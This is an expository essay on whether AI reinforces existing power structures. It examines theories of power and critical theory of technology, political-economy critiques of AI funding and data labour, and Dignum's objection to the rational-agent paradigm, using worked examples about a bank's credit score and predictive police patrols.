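# Whether AI reinforces existing power structures, and the proposals for a social framing of AI

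## The claim and the terms it uses

Some social critics of technology, including computer scientists, claim that artificial intelligence (AI) reinforces existing power structures. They mean that AI, as people now research, build and use it, mostly strengthens the companies, states and social groups that were already powerful. Many also argue that AI researchers picture intelligence as a single agent choosing rationally, and that this picture keeps them from seeing how their work affects society. Some of these critics want to replace it with a social framing of AI that draws on feminist and African philosophy.

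The computer scientist Virginia Dignum makes two claims in one sentence of *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), writing, "Current AI paradigms strengthen existing power structures and prevent a truly societal understanding" of what AI means for humanity. The claim about power structures concerns effects, meaning who ends up with more money, control or standing, and someone with the right records could check it. The claim about understanding concerns framing, meaning the concepts researchers use to think about AI. Neither claim implies the other. Researchers who understand social life very well might still build tools that only large firms can afford, and a naive picture of intelligence might still lead to tools that spread influence widely.

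Dignum's paper is a position paper without measurements, so its claim about AI's effects is a premise. She thinks AI can do good as well as harm, and she took part in a study of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals which concluded that AI could help with 134 of their targets and hinder 59. She treats AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work, and she thinks that power structures shape AI as much as AI maintains them. Her wording is more open where she discusses feminist theory and says that one has to analyse how AI systems "may or may not reinforce" power structures. One can try to answer that question if "power", "paradigm" and "reinforce" each have a settled meaning.

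### Power

In a hypothetical example, a bank used to employ loan officers to decide who could borrow. It now buys a scoring system from a software firm. The system uses past loans to predict how likely each applicant is to repay, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below a cut-off.

Political theorists usually approach power in three steps, which Steven Lukes summarizes in an encyclopedia article on his website (2012). Power in general is the capacity to bring about significant effects. Power over other people is the capacity to affect them in ways that damage their interests, and it is easiest to see when two parties want different things and one of them wins. Robert Dahl studied power this way in New Haven, in work published in 1961. He examined key public decisions to see whether a supposed ruling elite regularly got its way. He found that different groups won on different issues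 and concluded that there was no such elite. In the invented case, this kind of power is visible when a refused applicant complains, but the bank stands by the score and wins.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl had counted only open disputes. Powerful people can also control which issues come up for a decision. Suppose the bank's appeal form lets an applicant correct a wrong address but has no place to ask whether a bank should score people by address at all. The bank never has to reject that objection because the form gives applicants no way to raise it.

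Lukes went further, arguing that people may want what suits the powerful, or think nothing else possible, because the powerful have shaped their beliefs, intentionally or not. If residents of a poor district come to regard the score as a measure of their own worth and stop applying, the powerful have no dispute to win and no grievance to keep off the agenda. It is hard to know when this has happened. The residents could be silent but only pretending to consent. The political scientist James Scott, whom Lukes cites, studied slaves, serfs and prisoners and found that they acted out consent in public while dissenting behind the scenes. People may also have lowered their hopes to what looks feasible, with or without anyone's encouragement. According to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013), Lukes's definition is that A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary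 to B's interests. To apply it, an observer needs to know B's interests independently of what B says, and there is no agreed method for that.

The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault described power as working through people, who learn to watch and correct themselves according to a norm. A borrower who arranges her spending to raise her credit score would be an example. Foucault doubted that power is always a relation between identifiable parties.

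Structural power is the ability to set the conditions under which others act, rather than to win a particular dispute. It overlaps with setting agendas and shaping beliefs. If the software firm sells its score to every bank in the country, it has a great deal of structural power, although it never meets or argues with an applicant. Most claims about AI and power concern this kind of power, so counting lawsuits or votes would not settle them.

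Lukes deliberately sets aside the power people have to achieve things together and power that serves others' interests, such as a good teacher's. Both kinds also matter for AI. Whether AI lets people do more is a separate question from whether it gives someone else more control over them, and it may do both. An applicant who gets a loan can open a shop, for example, and the same transaction may give the software firm more control over the whole town's credit.

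### Two meanings of "paradigm"

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made "paradigm" a common word in the 1960s. It means the shared assumptions, model solutions and standards of success that organise a research field. Critics of AI use the word for two different things.

One is the picture of the rational agent, a system that chooses the action with the best expected result, given its goals and beliefs. Dignum mainly has this picture in mind. She finds it in the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and on both sides of the field's oldest technical divide, between programming explicit logical rules and letting a machine learn patterns from data.

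The other is large-scale deep learning, which means training large neural networks on very large collections of examples. In *Artificial Intelligence as Socio-Historical Formation*, Hadil Ayoub (2026) quotes the critic Yarden Katz, who argues that "AI" has become a label for a muddle of techniques that share only their reliance on costly computing power and huge stores of centralised data. Katz's complaint is about money and ownership, so it would stand even if researchers gave up the rational-agent picture.

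Whether a system is a rational agent doesn't depend on how expensive it is. A small planning program on an old laptop can be a textbook rational agent and cost almost nothing, while a large network that labels photographs pursues no goals in the world. Evidence that deep learning is expensive, and therefore favours rich firms, thus supports the effects claim but not Dignum's objection to individual rationality. To connect the two, a critic would have to show that researchers adopted the expensive methods, or keep using them, because of how they picture intelligence.

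### What "reinforce" could mean

Suppose the bank's loan officers used to approve 60 of every 100 applicants from a richer district and 40 of every 100 from a poorer one.

"Reinforce" may mean that a system preserves a gap. Suppose that the bank, using the score, approves 70 per cent of applicants from the richer district and 50 per cent from the poorer one, where its loan officers approved 60 and 40. The difference is still 20 points, and a critic who compares the result with equality will say that the new software continues an old inequality. A defender will point out that more people in the poorer district now get loans. They do not disagree about any fact. Even the size of the gap depends on how one expresses it. The poorer district's approval rate has risen from 67 to 71 per cent of the richer district's, but its refusal rate has gone from 1.5 times the richer district's to nearly 1.7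 times. The loan officers' decisions were unequal too, so a comparison with equality can show that something is wrong with lending in this town, but not that AI made any difference.

To say that the system widens the gap, one has to compare it with the earlier human process. If the system approves 70 and 45, the gap has grown from 20 to 25, and in that sense the system has made things worse, although the poorer district gets more loans than before. The comparison requires records of the officers' decisions and some assurance that nothing else changed in the meantime, since a factory closing in the poorer district could produce the same figures.

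Finally, a system may make a gap harder to contest. Suppose the score approves 60 and 45, so that the gap shrinks to 15. A refused applicant could once ask the officer for a reason and come back with a letter from an employer. Now the clerk at the counter sees a number, and the software firm keeps the formula secret. The old officers are a low standard for comparison, since some of them may have been bigots who gave no reasons either. A better comparison is with an available alternative, perhaps a score that uses ten published factors, predicts repayment almost as well and lets an applicant challenge each factor. Compared with that alternative, the bank has entrenched its position even though it narrowed the gap.

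It makes sense to blame the makers of a technology for how they built it only if they had a workable alternative. People have long argued about whether technology leaves such choices open, and critical social theorists have written the most about it.

### Critical social theory and technology

Critical social theory aims to expose and change relations of domination as well as describe them. The name comes from the Frankfurt School, a circle of German philosophers and sociologists, though writers now extend it to feminist, Marxist and decolonial work. Max Horkheimer's essay *Traditional and Critical Theory* (2002), first published in German in 1937, explains the programme by contrasting it with traditional theory. A traditional theory is a set of linked propositions, a few of them basic, which scientists check against facts. It yields conditional statements, such as that we should expect event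 q if circumstances a, b, c and d hold, but event r if d is missing. The bank's score has this form, since it predicts default given a particular income, address and history.

Horkheimer wanted people to develop such knowledge as fully as possible, but he objected to the way its practitioners understand themselves. They take their facts as given from outside and regard the use of their results as no part of their thinking. He argued that they therefore help to conserve the existing state of affairs, whatever they privately believe about the value of their work. The critical theorist studies society itself. The theorist thinks that abuses follow from the way society is organised, so he does not set out to remove particular ones, and he distrusts words like "useful" and "productive" as the present order defines them. He treats class distinctions and the division of labour as things that people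 made and could decide to make differently. In the bank example, a traditional researcher would try to predict default more accurately, while a critical one would ask why people in the poorer district depend on this bank's decision.

It is hard for a critical theorist to find out that he is wrong. Horkheimer admitted that victory and defeat in political struggle only vaguely resemble the testing of a hypothesis. He would not rely on the judgment of the oppressed either, since he thought that even the working class's situation did not guarantee correct knowledge. Lukes faces the same difficulty, and it makes critical theory better at raising questions about AI than at settling them.

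Herbert Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, applied this way of thinking to machinery. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, he wrote, a rational individual judged for himself and therefore came into conflict with the standards around him. Large-scale industry changed the meaning of the word, so that a rational person became an efficient one, who picks the best means to a goal he did not set. Marcuse called this technological rationality. Philosophers also use the term instrumental reason for reasoning about the best means to a given end without examining the end itself.

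Marcuse's example is a motorist who plans a trip from highway maps. Signs direct him, and someone has built a car park where the view is best. All of this serves his safety and comfort, he gets what he wants, and anyone who protested would look like a crank. Marcuse saw the same pattern in the "scientific management" of Frederick Taylor, who promised to replace the arbitrary will of bosses with exact laws that bound managers and workers alike. Marcuse considered this a streamlined form of autocracy, understandably, since a worker can argue with a foreman's whim but hardly with a law of nature. A credit score can put an applicant in the same position, because the bank's decision looks to her like a fact about herself. But the motorist is also a problem for Marcuse's side, because the man is content, and saying that he has lost anything requires accepting something like Lukes's third step.

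In 1941 Marcuse still thought that technics could serve liberty as well as authoritarian rule. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he described a system that absorbs or repels every alternative. If his later view was right, there is little point in comparing the bank's score with a better one.

In *Democratic Rationalization*, Andrew Feenberg adopted Marcuse's idea that machines have social assumptions built into them, but drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. Usually several designs would work, and people with different interests settle which one to build. Early bicycles, for example, came in two kinds, a fast, unstable one with a high front wheel for sportsmen and a safer one with equal wheels for getting about. Both were in use for years, and the high wheeler looks like a clumsy stage on the way to the modern bicycle only in hindsight.

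The history of steamboat boilers shows how politics can shape a technical design. After burst boilers caused several deadly accidents in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to build safer ones. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted regulation, and Congress did not pass effective laws until 1852, by which time steamboat accidents had killed 5,000 people. Thicker walls and safety valves sharply reduced the accident rate, and soon nobody thought of a safety valve as an extra expense. Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for the social demands that engineers absorb into a design in this way.

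Feenberg's cases make it hard to maintain that technology never leaves a choice. But he picked them in hindsight, they ended well, and people had to wait thirty-six years for the safety valve. The existence of several possible designs also doesn't explain why some people get to choose and others don't. In another essay, *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg grants that the sociology of technology he builds on has trouble explaining differences in power.

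Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, had meanwhile asked whether machines themselves could have political properties. He thought that they could, in two ways. A design can settle a dispute in a community, sometimes without anyone intending it. His most useful example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand. But each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone. Nobody had plotted this. Agricultural research had simply favoured large producers for decades. (Winner's more famous example, the bridges that Robert Moses supposedly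 built too low for the buses of the poor, is less safe, since later scholars have disputed the story.)

The harvester widened a gap compared with the earlier process, and Winner also explains how such a result becomes harder to contest. People have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Once they have bought the equipment, bred tomatoes tough enough for the machine and got used to the new routine, that freedom is practically gone.

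Winner's other category is more contentious. Some technologies, he argued, require a particular distribution of power, or are at least strongly compatible with one. An atom bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government. Advocates of solar power make the weaker claim that small, scattered installations suit local self-government without guaranteeing it. Feenberg disagrees with Winner here, because he regards hierarchy as something that societies chose and could design out. On Winner's view, societies can choose a more democratic version of large-scale deep learning only if it is merely compatible with central control, like most of the technologies he discusses, and does not require it as the bomb does.

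The philosopher Rosalie Waelen argues that AI ethics already resembles a critical theory. *Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory* (2022) shows that the principles AI ethicists invoke most often, such as transparency, privacy and autonomy, can each be read as a concern about power. For instance, people who demand an explanation of a credit score want a way to contest the bank's decision. Waelen also points out that AI ethicists, like critical theorists, want to change society and care fundamentally about people's emancipation.

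Bhaskar Mitra (2026) makes a stricter distinction in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, between "liberal" and "critical" frames in information retrieval, the research behind search engines. Researchers in the liberal frame specify a good system, one that is fair or transparent, while those in the critical frame start from a good society, which for Mitra means one without domination. For example, when an image search for "CEO" returns mostly white men, the liberal remedy is to adjust the ranking. Mitra suggests using the results page to teach how women's and minorities' work came to be undervalued. He considers most fairness research in his field since 2018 liberal, though he grants that much of it has critical roots.

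Waelen describes what the principles are for, and Mitra describes what researchers do with them, so both can be right. But they would classify the same work differently. If an engineer adjusts the bank's score until it makes equally few mistakes in both districts, she is helping to emancipate the applicants on Waelen's reading, and making one part of the existing order run better by Horkheimer's definition.

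## The view that AI serves those who own and fund it

The engineer who adjusts the bank's score works for a firm that needs investors, and the firm sells to a bank that wants to lose less money on loans. Some critics think that these two facts explain more about AI than anything the engineer does. They work in political economy, the study of how ownership and politics shape each other, and their argument has five premises:

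1. Leading AI systems need capital, data and labour on a very large scale.
2. The people who supply the capital decide what to build.
3. They choose what is useful to them.
4. They use their wealth to influence the rules.
5. Other people bear much of the cost.

If all five are true, AI will tend to make its owners more powerful even when every engineer means well. This can happen without a conspiracy, as in Winner's account of the tomato harvester.

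The need for capital is the easiest premise to support. In *AI's railroad to corruption* (2026), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman compares the AI boom with the building of the American railways. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that spending on data centres for AI in the United States will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of the country's output, compared with 2.24 per cent a year for the railways between 1870 and 1890. Zuckerman notes that a student could start Facebook in a dormitory, but training a leading AI model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. Verdegem (2021), in *AI for Everyone?*, adds that only a few corporations also have the data and can afford the best researchers. Critics who extend this argument to all AI claim too much, because it applies to the largest systems, and the bank's score would run on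 an office computer.

Investors can decide what to build because they own it, but they still need customers, and a firm that sells to the public has to make something the public wants. One could argue from this that what is useful to owners is useful to everyone. The best reply is that the customer is often not the person the system is used on, as when a bank buys a credit score to assess a loan applicant. This reply works well for software that scores, watches or manages people, but less well for a chatbot that someone uses for her own purposes.

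### Lobbying and the choice of what to build

*AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), by Ericson, Carli, Dignum and a fourth colleague, makes the argument in openly anti-capitalist terms. The four call present AI policy neoliberal, meaning that it relies on markets and private firms to direct the technology and leaves governments to keep the risks acceptable. Much of the paper is about the idea of the rational, self-sufficient individual, which they find in both law and AI. They also name three mechanisms by which policy reflects and reinforces the power of capital: corporate lobbying, the pursuit of kinds of AI useful to capital, and the passing of costs to society and the environment.

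The paper offers little evidence on lobbying. It cites a ranking of the most heavily lobbied European Union laws, and it mentions corporate resistance to the EU's AI Act and the Trump administration's proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, but it does not trace any clause of a law to a company's request. Its main complaint about the content of the AI Act is that the Act exempts police, migration and security authorities from some of its limits on biometric identification and its transparency duties. Those exemptions help state agencies, and the paper does not show that companies asked for them.

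People who are not Marxists also believe that industries influence their regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the free-market economist George Stigler, who wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Economists call this regulatory capture. It is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI. However, people who accept Stigler's theory often conclude that governments should regulate less, which makes his support awkward for anti-capitalists.

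Ericson and colleagues say that the vast majority of resources for AI research goes to "centralising" varieties. They imagine small systems, each designed for one place and one problem, that would waste less energy and help to find bias instead of repeating it. They say little about why investors prefer the centralising kind, but a plausible reason is that the owner of a central system can charge everyone who uses it.

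The main example in *AI Policy for Whom?* is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its seller, Northpointe, promised less bias and more accuracy. According to the paper, the program reproduced racial bias and hid it behind a claim to objectivity. This shows how a company can profit from looking neutral. But the buyers were public authorities, and a court's wish for a cheap, defensible number seems to explain the purchase as well as the interests of capital do. To show that investors steer the technology, a critic would need cases in which a useful system was feasible and nobody would pay for it because it promised no profit or control. The paper has no such cases, although Winner had roughly that kind of evidence about agricultural research.

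### Minerals, data and labour

There is better evidence about whom AI harms. Kate Crawford's book *The Atlas of AI* (2021) did much to interest researchers in the question. Crawford treats AI as an extractive industry and traces its supplies to their sources. She visits a lithium mine in Nevada, because batteries need lithium, and an Amazon warehouse where software sets the pace of work. She also describes collections of police mugshots that researchers have used to test face recognition without the consent of the people pictured. She argues that "the cloud" depends on mines, warehouses and other people's records, and that its owners rarely pay the full price of any of them.

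Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) conclude in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, that AI's environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few rich actors collect the benefits. They reviewed existing research and interviewed six experts, though they say the interviews only illustrate their framework. They also cite companies' own figures, such as Google's statement that its emissions in 2024 were 51 per cent higher than in 2019. Such figures show that the environmental burden is growing, but not who bears it.

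The data come largely from people who wrote or photographed something for another purpose. According to Zuckerman, the Microsoft researcher Brent Hecht reportedly called the use of this material "the largest theft of labour in human history" in an internal document. His statement is not the company's public view.

AI companies also need people to label images, rate a model's answers and screen out violent or sexual material. Researchers call this data work, and companies in rich countries often buy it through outsourcing firms in poorer ones. Perrigo (2023) brought this work to wide attention with *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a report on the Kenyans who helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

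More recent figures are no better. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A worker in the middle of both ranges would earn about $1.15 an hour. Eighty-nine respondents saw graphic content at work, 60 of them every day. A majority said they had worked directly for a large technology company, and 51 named OpenAI.

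In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) found 17 data labour firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Their map is more reliable on the firms' locations than on their size, since it lists one firm as having more than three million employees. They also surveyed 81 current and former workers. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 42 reported $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average that the researchers put at $590. Of the 62 who gave their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight a day. Of 63 workers, 52 said they feared reprisals if they spoke up, which helps to explain why outsiders know so little about the work.

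Neither survey is representative. Both teams found their respondents through workers' organisations, and Mophat Okinyi, a former data worker, co-wrote both papers, so some people may have answered both surveys. People with a grievance are also more likely to join such organisations and respond to such surveys. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, most respondents had left their jobs, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for one company, Sama. But Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on online gig work and found the same complaints about low pay and lack of recognition, so these complaints are not limited to Sama's former staff.

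The national average may also be the wrong comparison. Wilson and colleagues report that 67 per cent of Kenyans aged 15 to 34 are unemployed, and for many of them the alternative to data work is no work. A defender of the industry can say that it makes these workers better off. The researchers accept that it brings income to places with few formal jobs, but add that the shortage of jobs allows employers to pay so little. Both statements are true, but the two sides use different standards of comparison, as the bank's critic and defender did.

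Some data workers are well paid. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters who look for doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates in the more skilled jobs. Such wages refute the claim that AI depends on cheap labour everywhere, but they fit a narrower claim, which an orthodox economist would also accept, that companies pay people according to how hard they are to replace. Some firms have also begun to treat ordinary annotators better. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, mentions several teams that have tried new pay structures and mental-health support.

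### What the critics would change

Ericson and colleagues propose three main kinds of remedies. The first is a set of penalties other than fines, because a large company can treat a fine as a business expense. To change what managers worry about, a regulator could instead suspend a system, bar its maker from government contracts, order an independent audit or redesign, or list high-risk systems in a public register. If the bank's score were unlawful, the bank would have to stop using it rather than pay a fine and continue.

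They would also give rights over a system to the people it affects. Warehouse workers supervised by software, or residents of a district with predictive policing, could contest a system, have it stopped and help design it. The suggested means include trade union bargaining, assessments in which the community has a say, and cooperatives that manage their members' data. These rights are meant to move the decision earlier, before a company has spent its money and people have got used to the system.

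The most ambitious remedy is public planning. The state would decide where AI is appropriate and pay for data pools, computing centres and laboratories outside commercial control, much as some countries pay for public broadcasters. This would give investors less control over what is built. The proposal includes no cost estimate, a serious omission when private investors are spending trillions.

If companies capture regulators, as Stigler's theory holds, they have more to gain from capturing a more powerful one. The authors would limit lobbying, publish conflicts of interest and make it harder for officials to move to the companies they oversaw. These measures are sensible, but the companies would lobby against them too. A government that plans AI may also plan it for its own purposes. The authors concede this when they warn that public money for military AI, predictive policing or automated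 welfare checks builds in "authoritarian logics" even in democracies. They therefore want public investment to be open and subject to democratic control.

### Whether to reclaim AI or refuse it

All these remedies assume that AI would be worth having under different control. Ericson and colleagues say they want to reclaim technology, and Verdegem argues for a "radical democratisation" of AI. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing, disagrees. He argues in his book *Resisting AI* (2022) that AI in its present form is hierarchical by nature, and he makes the case more briefly in the essay *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023).

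McQuillan's argument starts with how AI systems learn. A machine-learning system adjusts itself to reduce the gap between its output and the output its makers want. The statistical patterns it finds hold for groups, but they are a poor guide to any one person and miss unusual cases. When a benefits office uses such a system to decide a claim, the claimant's own account of her life counts for less than the prediction. Officials who already ration benefits or hospital beds can then do so faster and with less thought. McQuillan concludes that the real product of AI is insecurity, for people who may lose their jobs to it and for people whose income depends on its decisions. He wants a movement to replace AI with a different kind of computing that starts from people's control over their own affairs.

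McQuillan also thinks that critics should stop mentioning AI's potential for good, since the harms are proven and the benefits speculative. That was wrong even when he wrote it. Wilson and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, credit systems that learn from large data sets with better flood and wildfire warnings, earlier detection of disease and breakthroughs in predicting how proteins fold. The protein example also counts against the claim about hierarchy, because predicting the shape of a molecule doesn't involve ranking people. His argument is much stronger against systems that sort people, like the bank's score. But even there, he writes that who sets up the AI is a crucial question of power, and this would matter less if every version were hierarchical. He could answer that only the rich can afford to set it up, but then the problem is ownership, as Ericson and colleagues say,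 and changing the ownership might fix it.

In Winner's terms, McQuillan thinks that AI requires hierarchy, as the atom bomb does, while Ericson and colleagues think that people could design it differently. They differ less in practice, because Ericson and colleagues accept that a democratic public might refuse or undo some systems. Crawford's position is somewhere between theirs. She calls for a politics of refusal and rejects the idea that tools which serve capital, armies and police must also suit schools and hospitals, but she does not ask people to give up every use of AI.

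Many data workers want better pay and conditions rather than public ownership or abolition. Pidoux and colleagues, who include five members of the African Content Moderators Union, report that the workers object to their conditions and not to the work itself. They want employers to recognise it as a skilled occupation and to pay and protect them accordingly. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on another Kenyan group, the Data Labelers Association, which is also fighting over pay. These people would lose their jobs if McQuillan's movement succeeded. He doesn't say who would provide better ones, though he could argue that they deserve them.

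### How often critical researchers discuss capitalism

In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) found that critics who discuss capitalism form a rather separate group within AI criticism. The researchers searched a large index of academic literature for articles that combined AI with terms such as "feminism", "racism", "capitalism" and "Marx". They removed irrelevant results by hand, leaving 300 articles with about 2.6 million words in total, and used a program to sort these into six groups by similarity of vocabulary.

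Two of the groups, totalling 95 articles, centred on capital, labour, power and surveillance. Words beginning with "capitalis-" appeared about 16 times per article in these groups and fewer than four times in the others. The other articles used "gender" more than twice as often and "bias" more than four times as often. The researchers conclude that ideas about gender, and to some extent race, have entered ordinary AI research, while Marxist writers mostly address one another. In a rougher count, only about 0.7 per cent of articles on AI in the social sciences and humanities mentioned Marx or capitalism in their title, abstract or keywords.

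The researchers admit that their search terms partly determined the result. They searched for articles about capitalism, so the figure of 95 in 300 is weak evidence of how common the subject is. The groups also differ in vocabulary partly because the program sorted the articles by their words. The finding that talk of capitalism is concentrated in certain articles, while talk of gender is spread widely, still stands. The researchers favour more Marxist work on AI, but they warn that such work may lack empirical grounding. The warning applies well to *AI Policy for Whom?*, which has the same first author.

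### Testing the argument

Nearly everything in the five premises was also true of the railways. They needed vast capital, their owners chose the routes and bribed politicians, and other people bore many of the burdens. So the argument may be about capitalism, with AI as the latest example. Ericson and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they end by quoting the writer Ted Chiang: "Fears about technology are fears about capitalism". Several of their concrete proposals, such as limits on lobbying, would apply equally to the oil or drug industries.

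The critics' explanation can be true of AI even if it also applies to other industries, and they can point to features of AI that the railways lacked. Schön and colleagues note that AI's demand for computing has grown much faster than that of the information technology sector as a whole, and that companies in many industries use the same few models, so a fault or a price change can spread widely. Zuckerman expects AI companies to gain hidden influence over people's choices as AI becomes the main way of finding information. Moderators' decisions also become training material for the systems that automate moderation, which had no equivalent in the work of laying railway track. These features add to the critics' general case about capitalism, though they mostly concern how far owners' power reaches rather than why owners have it.

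This view is harder to apply to China, because if the state directs AI there, "those who own and fund it" cannot mean only private capital. Ericson and colleagues list China among the places where neoliberal ideas prevail in AI policy, but they offer no evidence for this, and it is not obvious that a government which directs whole industries trusts markets to regulate themselves. Critics can reply that China has capitalists too, and Verdegem counts Alibaba and Tencent among the leading AI companies. A better reply is to restate the argument so that AI serves whoever controls investment, whether an investor or a ministry. This version fits both China and the police exceptions in the AI Act. But it gives up the claim that capitalism is the root of the problem, and it implies that public ownership alone would not solve it.

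The last objection is that no observation could count against the view. Ericson and colleagues hold that the AI Act embodies neoliberal assumptions, but also that companies strongly resisted it. They describe two imaginary states facing a shortage of health workers, one that promotes AI and one that does nothing and lets the market supply AI, and in their account both end up serving the market. A research programme funded by two foundations of the Wallenbergs, Sweden's best-known business family, supported their paper. If capital funds what is useful to it, we would not expect it to fund an anti-capitalist paper. One can answer that tolerating critics makes the rich look open-minded, but someone who accepts that answer will find support for the theory in anything the rich do.

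A better defence is to test the premises one at a time. The critics would be wrong about the need for capital if small groups regularly trained leading models on modest budgets. They would be wrong about influence if legislatures kept passing and enforcing strict rules that the largest companies opposed. The premise about costs has already had a small test. Economists since Adam Smith have expected unpleasant work to pay more than otherwise similar pleasant work, because employers must compensate people for doing it. The critics expect no such premium where workers have few alternatives. When Wilson and colleagues compared the Kenyan workers' pay with how often they saw graphic content, they found no consistent relation, even after allowing for hours and experience. With 134 volunteers this is weak evidence, but finding a premium would have counted against the critics.

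## The objection to treating intelligence as individual rationality

The argument about owners holds however AI researchers define intelligence. Dignum thinks the definition also matters, because treating intelligence as the rationality of a single agent leaves out most of what happens once people start using a system.

### The rational agent

A rational agent faces a set of possible actions, each of which may lead to various outcomes. It has a probability for each outcome and a number, the utility, for how good that outcome would be. It multiplies the two, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

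Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

where s runs over the outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent does a, and U(s) is the utility of s.

Suppose the bank earns $100 on a loan that the applicant repays and loses $600 on one that she doesn't. If her score implies a 90 per cent chance of repaying, the expected gain from lending is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600, or $30. Refusing her earns nothing, so the bank lends. At 85 per cent, the bank would expect to lose $5, so it refuses. A bank that wants only profit will set its cut-off at the break-even point, about 86 per cent. The calculation leaves out the loan's effect on the applicant, though the bank could include it.

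Russell and Norvig's textbook sorts the approaches to AI by whether researchers want a machine to match people or to meet an ideal standard, and by whether they care about its thinking or its behaviour:

| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Model how people actually reason, and check the model against psychological experiments | Draw correct conclusions by the rules of logic |
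| **Acting** | Behave so much like a person that a questioner can't tell the difference (the Turing test) | Choose the action with the best expected result |

Most of the field settled on acting rationally as its standard. An engineer can state that standard mathematically and derive a design that meets it, which is hard to do if the aim is to imitate a person. Dignum, who wants to expand this grid, grants that the assumption of rationality has advantages because it is simple, fits a wide range of situations, and yields predictions that experiments can refute. She also stretches it to cover machine learning by treating accuracy as what the system prefers.

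### What Dignum and Simon find wrong with it

Dignum has three objections to treating intelligence as individual rationality. The designers of a system can't foresee every option and consequence, and they don't fully know what they should be maximising. People mostly act on snap judgments, habit, social convention and relations of power, so a theory of rational choice predicts their behaviour badly. And an agent is usually unaware of its own part in its surroundings, so it can't cope with the changes that its actions cause.

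The complaint about habit applies to rational choice as a description of people. It isn't a reason to stop machines from choosing rationally, because a rational machine could use an accurate theory of how people act out of habit. The complaint about unknown goals is more serious, and Russell and Norvig accept much of it. In the current edition of their textbook, they warn that the usual approach is probably wrong in the long run, because nobody can write down a complete objective outside games and puzzles. For example, a self-driving car needs goals besides safety, because if safety were its only goal, it would never leave the garage.

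Economists had a similar argument long before. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon pointed out that anyone who really uses the formula must value every possible outcome, rank all of them consistently, attach a probability to each, and anticipate everything that might happen. He saw no evidence that people do this in complicated situations. He estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can go about 10²⁴ ways. A player who looks for a clearly good position, rather than the best one, may need to examine fewer than a hundred of them.

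Simon therefore described a person who stops searching when she finds something good enough. Someone selling a house might set a minimum price of $15,000 and accept the first offer that meets it. She raises her price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. This idea became known as bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers many accounts of effective behaviour that depart from perfect rationality.

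Simon also noticed that a group may lack the single scale of preference that the classical theory needs, because its members may prefer different things. He suggested giving each member a separate pay-off and looking for an option that meets everyone's minimum, but admitted that there may be none.

This work answers Dignum's worry about missing knowledge while keeping the idea of an agent that chooses actions to pursue its goals. She knows the work and already describes the agents of AI research as boundedly rational, but she still finds them individualistic. Her objection must therefore be to something other than the assumption of perfect calculation.

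### Ten patrols and two districts

The complaint that an agent ignores its own effects is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a city has two districts, Northside and Southside, with the same amount of crime. The police have recorded 60 incidents in Northside and 40 in Southside, perhaps because an earlier chief preferred to patrol Northside. A program assigns ten patrols a week, and each patrol records five incidents wherever it goes.

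If the program divides the patrols in proportion to the records, it sends six to Northside and four to Southside. They record 30 and 20 incidents, which brings the totals to 90 and 60, still a 60 to 40 split. The split stays the same however long the program runs, so new data neither increases the error nor corrects it.

If the program sends all ten patrols to the district with more records, Northside gains 50 incidents and Southside none. The totals are then 110 and 40, so Northside's share has risen from 60 to 73 per cent. After ten weeks it would be 93 per cent.

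An analyst can find the mistake by dividing the new records by the number of patrols. With proportional patrols, 30 incidents from six patrols and 20 from four both come to five per patrol, so she correctly concludes that the districts are equal. If every patrol goes to Northside for a week, she can't calculate a rate for Southside, so the correction works only if the police keep patrolling both districts.

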